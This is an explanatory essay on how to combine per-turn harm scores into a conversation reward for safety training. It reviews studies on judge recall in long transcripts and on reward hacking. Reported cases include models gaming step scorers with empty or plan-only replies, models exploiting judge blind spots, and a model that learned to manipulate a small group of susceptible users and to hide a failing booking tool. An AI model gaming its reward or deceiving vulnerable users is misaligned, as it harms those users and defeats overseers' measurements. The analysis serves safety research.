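When a trainer adds up harm scores, the harm already done is the same whatever the model does next, so it doesn't affect which reply is best, but it does when the trainer uses only the highest score. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a two-step problem in which the goal is to raise the lower of two rewards. This is equivalent to reducing the higher of two harm scores.

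Converted to the harm scale, the example works like this. The first reply scores 0 or 0.67 with equal probability, and the model can't influence it. The model then chooses between a mildly harmful reply, which always scores 0.33, and an uncertain reply, which scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. The expected maximum for each choice is:

| First reply | Mildly harmful second reply | Uncertain second reply |
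|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Scored 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Under the maximum, the uncertain reply is better after a clean first reply, but the mildly harmful one is better after a lapse, because its 0.33 no longer raises the maximum and a harmless reply would not lower it. Under the sum, the uncertain reply is better in both cases, since its expected harm is 0.1 instead of 0.33. After a lapse, the maximum therefore leads the model to choose the reply with more than three times the expected harm.

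To find the best policy, the learner needs to know the running maximum as well as the current situation. Nägele and colleagues give it both. In their example, an earlier method that leaves out the running maximum picks the same second action in both cases and gets an expected minimum reward of −0.5, compared with −0.15 for the best policy. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, reach the same conclusion for agents that try to get one very high reward. An agent that has already secured a reward of 6 should prefer an even chance of 12 or 0 to an even chance of 9 or 7, while an agent starting from nothing should prefer the 9 or 7.

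A chat model's input includes its own earlier replies but not the judge's scores. The model may be able to detect from those replies that a conversation has already gone badly, so training on a conversation's maximum harm score could teach it to behave differently after a lapse. The training might have no such effect if the model can't distinguish the replies that the judge scored as harmful from the others.

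Some early work on such objectives sought one excellent result. In *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) wanted to find the single best molecule for a drug, regardless of the others tried along the way. They illustrated the idea with a small grid of gold mines. An agent trained on total reward followed the bottom row and collected 27.5. An agent trained on the maximum took the top row, which contained the richest mine, and collected 26.8. Early in training, it also crossed squares with an 8-point penalty, since only the best mine counted. Their learning rule is reliable only when nothing in the environment is random. Work by Veviurko and colleagues and by Nägele and colleagues removed this restriction.

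In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed how a simulated moon lander behaved by changing only the rule for combining its rewards. With the sum, the lander learned to descend smoothly. With the maximum reward, it used its engines aggressively and risked crashing. With the minimum reward, which corresponds to maximum harm, it descended cautiously. With the sum minus the variance, it stayed in the air until the mission ended, because good and bad landings both produce extreme rewards.

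Nägele and colleagues instead penalized either the lander's top speed or the sum of its squared speeds. They varied the size of the penalty and trained five agents for each setting. Penalizing top speed consistently gave a better trade-off between landing well and keeping the top speed low.

These results support using the maximum when the worst moment matters most. But a crash ends the lander's flight, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves after the worst has happened.

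### Sum and minimum in mathematics training

The closest controlled comparison in language models comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve problems step by step and scored each step with a process reward model. They had trained this reward model on solutions whose steps people had marked as correct or incorrect. Higher scores were better and mistakes received negative scores, so the minimum score corresponds to the maximum harm score.

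In the sum version, a step received credit for its own score and all later ones. In the minimum version, every step up to and including the worst received the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led the model to the mistake. The steps after it received 0 because they couldn't change the minimum. Cheng and colleagues approximated the minimum version with a weighted average that gives far more weight to low scores.

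In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight solutions to each of about 8,000 problems. Some training runs used only the step scores, while others also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

With the sum, runs using step scores alone and runs with added answer checks both collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before training. With the minimum, both kinds of run remained stable for more than 200 steps. Their best saved versions averaged about 49% with step scores alone and 53% with answer checks. Most of that difference comes from one test, on which the scores were 60.0% and 82.5%.

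The stability didn't last when the step scores were the only reward. Near training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every experiment without answer checks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that using the minimum suppresses reward hacking, because strong steps can no longer make up for a bad one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) says the method helps delay reward hacking, which fits the evidence better.

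That paper reuses Cheng and colleagues' code with a different step scorer. One of its models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 4 points higher on average than the same model trained on correct answers. The result suggests that the minimum can work with another scorer, but it isn't a second comparison of the minimum with the sum, because the three training scenarios differ in where the reward comes from.

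Checking a tenth of the answers prevented the failure near step 270, but it didn't prevent collapse in every run. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had begun to mark long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and the collapse came only five steps after the first of these.

### Three learned shortcuts

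Cheng and colleagues found three ways in which the models exploited the step scores, each with a different cause.

A model trained on the sum of its step scores learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. The scorer gave planning steps high scores, which could outweigh the penalties for mistakes. In one example, the model answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each with its own heading, about which identities to use, but never put in any numbers. Another example, used in training, had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely. Training on the minimum score made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

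Another model stopped using blank lines, which the software treated as the end of a step, so its whole solution counted as one step. This happened when the trainer compared solutions by their average score per step, which penalised solutions with more steps even if their total reward was the same. The comparison, not the minimum, caused the problem, and Cheng and colleagues avoided it by using an average per token.

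When step scores were the only reward, the most common shortcut was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The scorer receives only the problem and the steps so far, so it can't detect that no more steps will follow. It gave these replies high scores, and they caused the failure near step 270. Cheng and colleagues consider this shortcut inevitable when a scorer of this kind provides the only reward.

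### From solution steps to conversation turns

In the mathematics experiment, training on summed scores collapsed at training step 25, but this doesn't show that training on summed harm would collapse too. A step in a solution could earn a positive score, so a model could increase its total by writing more planning steps. When the reward is minus the summed harm, no turn can increase it.

Scoring a conversation by its worst turn is more relevant when safe turns earn credit. On Zhu and colleagues' scale from −3 to 3, for example, good replies can offset dangerous ones, much as planning steps offset mistakes in mathematics. A worst-case rule would prevent this.

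Ignoring everything after the worst step also makes more sense in mathematics than in conversation. One wrong step often invalidates the whole solution, so the steps after it usually have little value. But after a model gives a user a dangerous fasting plan, its later replies can determine whether the user acts on it.

The empty reply is the shortcut that most clearly carries over from mathematics, and it is easier to use with harm scores. In mathematics, it worked only if the scorer overrated "Happy Birthday", but a judge of harm would be right to give that reply 0.

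The remedy may also carry over. Cheng and colleagues had correct answers for only 800 of their 8,000 problems, which was enough in the main experiment. A developer could similarly check a tenth of training conversations to see whether the user got the help they needed. That check would be less reliable than comparing a number with the correct answer, so a tenth might not be enough.

A summed harm score depends on how harmful content is divided among replies. If each reply can score at most 1, a model trained to minimize the sum can lower its total by at least 0.6 by putting two dangerous suggestions that would each score 0.8 into one reply instead of two. Using the maximum score removes this incentive. Two separate replies have a maximum of 0.8, and a combined reply would score at least as much if the judge is consistent.

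### Averaging the worst few turns

A trainer can soften the maximum so that the score depends on more than one turn. One reason to do so is that the maximum may give the model little to learn from. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), which trains models to edit images over several turns, describes this problem for a reward that requires every turn to succeed. If each of K turns succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts will contain G × pᴷ complete successes on average. With eight conversations of 20 turns and a 90% chance that each turn is harmless, that is about one entirely harmless conversation. If every conversation in the group has a lapse and all lapses have the same score, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO, whereas an average would still distinguish a conversation with one lapse from a conversation with five.

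The simplest softened rule averages the scores of the two worst turns. In the weight-loss conversation these are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.5. A second lapse at 0.8 would raise the average to 0.8, whereas a score based only on the worst turn would not change. A third lapse at 0.8 would not raise the average further.

The next table compares this rule with two others. One averages the worst 10% of turns, with the number of turns rounded up. The other is the weighted average from *Stop Summation*, in which a turn with harm h has weight e^(h/T). A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the worst turn, while a large T brings the result closer to an ordinary mean.

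| Conversation | Maximum | Worst two | Worst 10% | Weighted, T = 0.1 | Weighted, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| The model stops after turn 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model adds 14 harmless turns | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| The model lapses again, at 0.8, in turn 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Six turns at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

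Averaging a fixed number of the worst turns works better here than averaging a fixed percentage, which brings back the incentive to pad. The padded conversation has 20 turns, so its worst 10% is two turns and its score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With 40 turns, the worst four would average 0.25. The weighted average with T = 1 also brings back this incentive, although it penalizes a second lapse more. At T = 0.1, it behaves almost exactly like the maximum.

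Averaging the worst two turns has its own weaknesses. It gives the steady conversation the same score as the original, even though the steady one contains three times as much harm in total. The trainer also has to divide by two when a conversation has only one turn. Otherwise a single reply at 0.8 would score 0.8, and adding a harmless turn would lower the score to 0.4.

Averaging the two highest turn scores also doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. For 40 harmless turns with a 2% error rate, the expected score falls from 0.44 under the maximum to 0.30. But the score for a single real lapse at 0.8 falls further, to 0.4, if the other turns are harmless. False alarms in a long conversation therefore weigh more, relative to a real lapse, than they did under the maximum.

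Experiments offer limited guidance on how soft the rule should be. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at three temperatures. Its average test score rose from 38.6% before training to 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. Most of the difference between T = 0.01 and T = 0.1 comes from two small tests, where it amounts to about four more correct answers. The best temperature for conversations could easily be different.

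Fu and colleagues tested the worst 10% as a way to choose between finished solutions. They weighted each solution's vote by either the model's average confidence or its confidence in the weakest 10% of stretches. When they kept the 90% of solutions with the highest scores, the weakest-10% rule beat the average in two of 14 combinations of model and test, tied in five and did worse in seven. When they kept only the top 10%, it did better in six, tied in three and did worse in five. Strict filtering may explain some of these wins, because the votes based on average confidence used all the solutions. None of these models trained on the score, so the experiment also doesn't show how easily a model could exploit it.

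A trainer can also keep the maximum and add part of another score. Hu and colleagues blend the worst turn with the average. With equal weights, the original weight-loss conversation would score 0.48 and the padded one 0.43, so padding would still lower the score a little. Adding a fifth of the sum to the maximum avoids this. The original and padded conversations both score 1.0, the steady one scores 1.1 and the one with a second lapse scores 1.16. However, adding the sum brings back some of the incentive to leave the conversation early.

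Zhu and colleagues instead used a weighted sum of the safety scores from each turn in their safety training. They gave more weight to turns whose scores varied a lot between rollouts, and also took the average safety level into account. This concentrates training on the turns where the model behaves inconsistently. A second lapse still affects the reward, as long as its turn has some weight.

None of these changes gives the model a reason to correct its mistakes. To teach that, the trainer has to reward corrections separately, and the reward must be smaller than the penalty for the mistake. If a correction earned 0.1, a model could increase its total reward by giving slightly wrong advice with a harm score of 0.05 and then correcting it.

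## Harm in rare turns that the judge misses

Besides raising false alarms, a judge can give a harmful reply a good score. The reward then doesn't penalize that reply, whichever formula the trainer uses.

### Measured harm and true harm

The true harm of a turn is the score that a judge with all the relevant facts would give it. Recall is the share of truly harmful replies that the actual judge flags. Suppose the judge gives a flagged reply its true score and a missed one 0. Then, on average,

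measured harm = true harm × recall.

The fasting plan in the weight-loss conversation has a true harm of 0.8. If the judge flags nine in ten plans of this kind, the expected measured harm is 0.72, and if it flags three in ten, 0.24. Training lowers measured harm, either by making the model's advice safer or by moving the model toward equally dangerous advice that the judge tends to miss. Switching from plans the judge flags nine times in ten to plans it flags three times in ten would cut measured harm by two thirds but leave true harm at 0.8.

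When the judge misses lapses, the expected sum and mean fall in proportion, but the expected maximum falls by less if a conversation contains several lapses. If recall is 50% and misses are independent, one lapse at 0.8 has an expected score of 0.4 under both the sum and the maximum. A second lapse at 0.8 adds another 0.4 to the expected sum but only 0.2 to the expected maximum, because it raises the maximum only if the judge missed the first. With a perfect judge, it would add nothing to the maximum. Under the maximum, a judge with 50% recall therefore restores some of the pressure against repeated lapses but halves the pressure against the first.

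### Rare harm, unrecognised harm and harm to a few users

Harm can stay out of the score for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Some harm is obvious but rare. If the model produces the fasting plan in one conversation in 10,000, a training run with 40,000 rollouts will contain about four such conversations. The judge may score all four correctly, but four examples provide little training signal. A better judge would make no difference, but more rollouts or simulated users who provoke the behaviour would help.

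Other harm is common but hard to recognise. The model might regularly recommend a supplement at a dose that only a pharmacist would know to be too high. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the judge would miss most of the extra cases too.

Finally, some advice harms only a few of the people who receive it. A 16-hour fast is harmless for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. A judge that scores the advice by its effect on an average user would give it a 0 every time, including when the user takes insulin.

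In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's safety ratings depend on what it is told about the user. Three chatbots answered questions about health and personal finance, and a language model rated the safety of their answers from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When it also saw a profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the rating stayed at 5 or 6.

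The drop from 5 to 3 corresponds to a rise from 0.33 to 0.67 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, so the judge without the profile gave half the harm score of the judge with it. The researchers did not validate the ratings against experts' ratings, and they advise caution about the exact size of the gap. But the gap appeared for all three chatbots and in both subjects.

These causes can also combine. If a harm of 0.8 affects 2% of users and the judge catches it half the time, it adds only 0.008 to the average score.

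### Judges and long transcripts

The best evidence on what judges miss in long texts comes from tests of guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose modes of two models separately. They took short texts that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, surrounded them with neutral Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 32,768 words, and had each guardrail classify the whole text.

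This is the share of unsafe texts that some of the guardrails flagged at three lengths:

| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

Average recall fell by 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. More than half of that loss had occurred by 4,096 words, about the length of a conversation with 20 replies of 200 words each. The loss varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points, while WildGuard lost 86. WildGuard had the better recall of the two at 256 words, so a test on short texts would have favoured the model that does worse on long ones.

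Part of WildGuard's collapse comes from outputs that were not valid verdicts, which Chen and colleagues counted as mistakes. At the longest length, these made up about 40% of its outputs. A trainer also has to decide how to score such outputs. Scoring them 0 would reward any conversation that causes the judge to produce one.

To test whether length itself lowered recall, they filled other texts with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless material. Recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, but most of the loss with harmless filler occurs because the unsafe passage becomes a smaller part of the text.

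A further test on six of the guardrails supports this. In texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, they flagged 47.8% of the unsafe examples. When the researchers hid the filler, the figure rose to 70.2%. When the researchers showed them only an equal amount of filler in place of the unsafe passage, the guardrails still flagged 24.0%. Some of the correct verdicts on full texts may therefore have depended little on the harmful passage.

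The result was similar when the filler was logged conversations between users and a chatbot instead of Wikipedia articles. Average recall for the same six guardrails fell from 68.7% to 27.3%.

### What dilution does to the penalty

For unsafe replies, as opposed to unsafe requests, average recall was 83.5% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. Applied to a lapse with a true harm of 0.8, these rates give expected penalties of

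0.8 × 0.835 = 0.67 and 0.8 × 0.336 = 0.27.

The expected penalty for the same dangerous reply would thus fall by 60%, assuming that a missed lapse scores 0 and that average recall applies to this reply. The lower figure also describes an extreme case. A 200-word fasting plan makes up about 17% of a conversation with six replies of that length and 5% of one with 20. Its share falls below 0.5% only when there are more than 200 replies.

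This dilution is separate from the effect of averaging, and it affects every aggregation rule. If the judge reads the whole transcript at once and added harmless turns make it less likely to notice the lapse, those turns lower even the expected sum and the expected maximum. A judge that scores each reply using only the text up to that point avoids part of this problem, because later turns can't affect a score it has already given.

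Recall may also fall where harm becomes more common, as in the later turns of the hostile conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied. Suppose 10% of early replies and 60% of late ones are harmful, and the judge's recall drops from 80% to 30%. The judge would flag 8% of early replies and 18% of late ones, so the measured rate would slightly more than double while the true rate rose sixfold.

### Sparse harm, position and the effect of more evidence

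In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found dilution in general-purpose language models. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. When the lists had more harmless sentences but the same number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models also missed more implicit insults than explicit ones, and generally did best when the harmful sentences came near the beginning.

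Chen and colleagues also found that their guardrails missed more harmful passages in the middle of a text than at either end. In replies, harmful passages were easiest to detect at the beginning. A judge's recall can therefore differ between the second reply and the twelfth even if the two are equally harmful.

The models in the numbered-list test were often roughly right about how many sentences were harmful but wrong about which ones. These errors could partly cancel out if harm is summed over the conversation. They would matter more if the trainer assigned credit turn by turn, because it would then penalize a harmless reply in place of a harmful one. The lists were random collections of unrelated social media posts, so the effects may be larger or smaller in conversations.

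*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict both studies. It tested six large models on 2,817 transcripts of attempts to get harmful help from a chatbot over several turns, asking each model to state the user's real goal in one sentence. Average accuracy rose from about 33% in the shortest quarter of the transcripts to 81% in the longest.

The task differs from spotting one harmful reply because an attacker who keeps talking often reveals more of the goal. A longer transcript therefore contains more evidence, whereas Wikipedia filler adds none. Length also varied with the source of the transcripts, and the models identified the goal in about 81% of transcripts written by people and 24% of those in an automatically generated set. Across individual transcripts, the correlation between length and accuracy was slightly negative, at about −0.15. The transcripts were also short,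 averaging 828 characters, although that average is hard to reconcile with the paper's division into quarters, in which the shortest quarter runs up to 1,500 characters.

Together, the three studies suggest that extra turns help a judge when they clarify the situation and hurt when they are irrelevant. The same conversation can contain both kinds of turn. Ten turns about a user's medical history could make it clear that a fasting plan is dangerous, while ten about recipes could make the plan harder to notice.

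### When training finds a blind spot

None of these studies trained a model against the judges they tested. A judge may miss a kind of harm, but training can't reinforce that harm if the model never produces it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this in mathematics. They trained a small model with GRPO, using a language-model judge as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. The product, which they call exposure, shows how often the model will be rewarded for that kind of answer when training starts.

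The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that kind of answer in 6 of the runs, and the model's own habits alone predicted it in 2.

The untrained model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues first planted examples in its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without planted examples, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. Chat models in long, hostile conversations already produce many harmful replies, so rarity would be less of an obstacle there.

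However, the model never exploited the judge on easy problems, where its honest answers usually earned the reward anyway. Harm scores often resemble the easy problems, because a missed lapse and a harmless reply both score 0. If a GRPO group contains seven harmless conversations and one missed lapse, all eight get the same reward and training reinforces none of them. If the other seven instead contain lapses that the judge catches and scores at 0.8, the missed lapse gets a reward 0.7 above the group average, and training makes it more likely. A blind spot in a pure harm score should therefore matter most in conversations that the model usually handles badly.

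A reward for helpfulness makes the problem much broader. Suppose a user asks for the fasting plan, and providing it gets 0.3 for helpfulness while refusing gets nothing. With a recall of 83.5%, the plan's expected reward is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.835, or about −0.37, so refusing gets more reward. If recall falls to 33.6%, the plan's expected reward rises to about 0.03, which is more than the model gets for refusing. Providing the plan gets more reward whenever recall is below 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%.

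Whether the model applies such a lesson elsewhere may depend on the kind of mistake the judge makes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The effect spread much further when a judge was wrong about a whole category. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in the training data, and the model then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it knew.

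By analogy, a judge that consistently misses bad advice about medicines may affect every conversation on the subject, while missing one strange reply may do little lasting damage. The analogy is loose because the category mistakes in that experiment were wrongful rejections, which taught the model to stay silent. Nobody seems to have tested whether missed harm spreads in the same way.

### Bad behaviour towards 2% of users

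*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on harm to a small group. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged them to give in.

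Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while it treated everyone else appropriately. This also happened when users were not explicitly described as gullible. The model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The experiment rewarded approval rather than low harm, and for these users that reward directly favoured bad advice. It therefore shows that training can produce harm aimed at a small group, but not that a harm score that misses some harm would produce it. The therapy conversations also had only one turn. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to make the harmful behaviour noticeably worse.

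They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in one setting the harm took a different form. When its booking tool failed, an assistant stopped falsely telling users that their booking had gone through and instead began to talk them out of booking, which was harder for judges to recognise as a problem.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) partly replicated this work in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, training 11 models in three of the same kinds of setting. Some models again learned to treat susceptible users worse than others, but the effect varied greatly. Larger models did this less than smaller ones in the therapy setting, but more in the settings where a general-purpose assistant gave advice or discussed politics. Half of the users in each setting were susceptible, so the study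 doesn't test whether 2% is enough for models to learn this, and no other published study seems to have replicated that result.

How readily a model learns to harm rare, susceptible users could depend heavily on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that the 2024 experiment collected 160 conversations at a time and trained only on the ten best and ten worst. With 2% of users susceptible, about three conversations in each batch would involve one of them, and an unusually well-received reply had a good chance of being selected. GRPO can reinforce a harmful reply to a susceptible user only if the model produces one in its few attempts at that prompt, and safety training makes that less likely. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned far more selective harm than their safety-trained versions.

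This protection was hard to assess in advance. Three of the models showed no selective harm before training, but by the end one of them was worse than the two smallest models in the same family. A sample of 100 replies before training didn't reliably predict which models would go wrong. Lyu and colleagues had more success with 4,000 samples and a known list of exploits, but neither a large sample nor a complete list is easy to obtain for harmful advice.

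### Scoring a transcript in pieces

If a judge overlooks harm in long texts, the trainer can split each text and have the judge check the pieces separately. Chen and colleagues divided texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if the guardrail flagged any piece. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct. For texts of 32,768 words, splitting into 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score of six guardrails from 40 to 78 out of 100. Guardrails that already performed well on long texts improved little or not at all.

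Splitting texts into pieces also causes more false alarms. At the longest length, the guardrails wrongly flagged about 16% of safe texts when checking them whole, 45% when checking them in 256-word pieces, and 75% with 64-word pieces. The rates might be even higher for real conversations, because the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that a guardrail flagged as unsafe before they built the texts. In training, false alarms that build up with length would again reward the model for keeping conversations short.

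The team reduced the damage by choosing the size of the pieces based on the text's length and splitting the text only if the first reading found nothing. The guardrails then had to process 1.4 to 2.9 times as much text, and the false alarm rate across all lengths still rose from 17% to 29%.

Scoring a conversation turn by turn avoids some of the dilution, but it may miss harm that comes from several turns combined. If one reply explains how to suppress hunger, another how to hide weight loss and a third how to avoid a doctor's questions, a judge that scores them separately could pass all three.

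### Judging each reply in context

The trainer can instead have the judge assess each reply separately, with the preceding conversation as context. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 in this way. After every reply, the model receives the full conversation and instructions to judge only the last message, taking into account where the user's requests are heading.

This can catch harm that builds up over several replies, but the judge again has to read long texts like those in which Llama Guard 3 missed most of the harm. An instruction to focus on the last message might prevent many of these misses, though *LongGuard* didn't test one. The judge also has to read much more. For a conversation with 20 turns of 200 words, it reads 42,000 words if it reads everything up to and including each reply, compared with 4,000 if it reads each turn once. If it reads each turn with only the three before it,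 it reads 14,800 words, but it can miss a connection to something the user mentioned earlier.

The trainer also has to decide which facts the judge can use to score a reply. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, has its judge assess each reply on the information available at that point, so later evidence can't make an earlier reply unsafe. Unsafe guidance also still counts if the model later corrects it. This is fair to the model, which can't respond to facts it hasn't seen. But if the user mentions after turn 5 that they take insulin, the fast the model already suggested is more dangerous than its score implies. The score measures whether the model behaved well given what it knew, which is not quite the same as the harm to the user.

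The judge needs information about the user to catch harm that falls on few users. Relying on users to provide it is not enough. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, but the ratings for vulnerable users still fell short of those from a judge without a profile. In training with simulated users, the trainer could show the judge a profile that is hidden from the model. The model might then learn to ask about medicines before it recommends a fast, or it might learn to treat every user as fragile. A developer would have to check for over-refusal as well as harm.

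### A judge kept out of training

A second judge whose scores never enter the reward can reveal harm that the first one misses. If average harm falls from 0.2 to 0.05 according to the training judge but stays at 0.2 according to the other, the model has probably learned to lower the training judge's scores without becoming safer. Eshuijs and colleagues used a separate judge for this reason and compared its ratings with their own on 150 replies. Its ratings matched those of the three researchers almost as well as theirs matched one another, but it rated the replies in the two advice settings as less harmful than they did, so it was better suited to tracking changes in harm than to measuring how much remained.

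Two judges can also miss the same things. In the experiment on capitals, Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five, and the trained models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. More judges help little when they share a weakness, such as sensitivity to dilution, which affected nearly every guardrail in *LongGuard*. A better check would use a different kind of evidence, such as a pharmacist's review of the advice on medicines.

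To keep the second judge's scores independent, developers must also avoid using them in later decisions. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the second judge rates best, that judge's score has become a training target too, and the released version may simply be the one whose lapses both judges miss.

Developers can measure the judge's recall by inserting replies that experts have rated as harmful into transcripts of different lengths and counting how many the judge flags. If it flags half of them, and it flags 5% of real conversations, the true share of conversations containing harm may be closer to 10%, ignoring false alarms. The estimate holds only if the inserted replies resemble the model's own harmful replies. Training may shift those towards kinds that the judge misses more often, so developers would need to repeat the test with new examples from the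 trained model.

Blocking one kind of worthless answer may also lead a model to exploit another. This happened in all four of the runs that Lyu and colleagues repeated with a fixed rule rejecting one such kind.

Checking for rare harm requires a large sample even with a perfect judge. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious lapse, a developer must find none in about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If the judge catches only 33.6% of lapses, the number rises to about 8,900. When checking for harm to a small group, it makes more sense to sample that group separately, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users.

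## From a rewarded shortcut to a learned habit

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends partly on how the developer uses the conversation score. The developer can use it as a reward, to pick the best of several samples, to build preference pairs or to choose which version to release, and these uses put very different amounts of pressure on the model.

### Four uses of one score

Suppose a model ends 5% of its conversations early, without doing any harm, and does at least a little harm in all the others. A developer generates 16 conversations from the same starting point and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. The chance that at least one of the 16 ends early is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If any do, the developer will keep one of them under all three aggregation rules.

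If the model then learns to imitate the winners perfectly, its exit rate rises from 5% to 56% after one round and to above 99.9% after a second.

This happens so fast only because there are no good conversations to choose over the early exits. If 45% of conversations were instead complete and harmless, and the developer broke ties at random, early exits would be chosen 10% of the time, and the rate would stay at 10% in further rounds. Breaking ties by helpfulness would bring it close to 0.

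Developers can also pick the best of several samples after release, which doesn't change the model. But a real user has only one conversation, so the system can compare candidates for the next reply but not whole conversations.

A preference pair consists of a better and a worse sample, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If the developer pairs conversations at random, only 9.5% of pairs compare an early exit with a longer conversation. That share rises to 56% if the developer pairs the best of 16 conversations with the worst. Extreme pairs give a clearer training signal about harm, but also about stopping early.

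In reinforcement learning, the size of the difference between rewards matters as well as their order. If a GRPO group contains one early exit and 15 conversations with a summed harm of 0.5 each, the exit's reward is 0.47 above the group's average and the others are 0.03 below it. A single update changes the model only slightly, but as exits become more common, they appear in more groups.

Choosing between finished versions exerts the least pressure, since it can't produce a behaviour that none of them has. Suppose two versions are identical except that one exits early in 2% of conversations and the other in 8%. If the summed harm averages 0.5 for a full conversation and zero for an early exit, the versions score 0.49 and 0.46. With 1,000 test conversations each and a standard deviation of 0.8 between conversations, the developer would pick the version that exits more often about 80% of the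 time.

Developers often combine these uses. Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues had their model imitate dialogues in which every reply was safe enough and the replies were helpful enough on average. Requiring every reply to be safe enough removes long dialogues more often than short ones. If each reply has a 95% chance of passing, 74% of six-turn dialogues survive but only 60% of ten-turn ones. The dialogues Hu and colleagues kept for imitation averaged 6.2 turns, compared with about 8 among the candidates, although other filters may explain part of the difference.

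### Blame for innocent turns

Credit assignment means working out which replies led to a score. GRPO skips this step when it gives every reply in a conversation the same score.

Suppose one of eight conversations contains the fasting plan, with a harm score of 0.8, and the other seven are harmless. If the reward is minus the sum of the harm scores in a conversation, the conversation with the plan is 0.7 below the average reward and each of the others is 0.1 above it. If all eight contain the same shopping list, these differences add up to zero, so training makes shopping lists neither more nor less likely. If the list appears only in the conversation with the plan and three of the harmless ones, the differences add up to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training discourages shopping lists.

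Accidents like this slow learning down but average out over many groups, while a real correlation persists. If users who ask for shopping lists are also more likely to ask for a fast, the lists will keep appearing in conversations with bad scores, and the model may learn to avoid them. Sometimes this is reasonable, because an earlier reply can steer a conversation towards harm. But the score doesn't show whether a reply caused the harm or merely tends to come before it.

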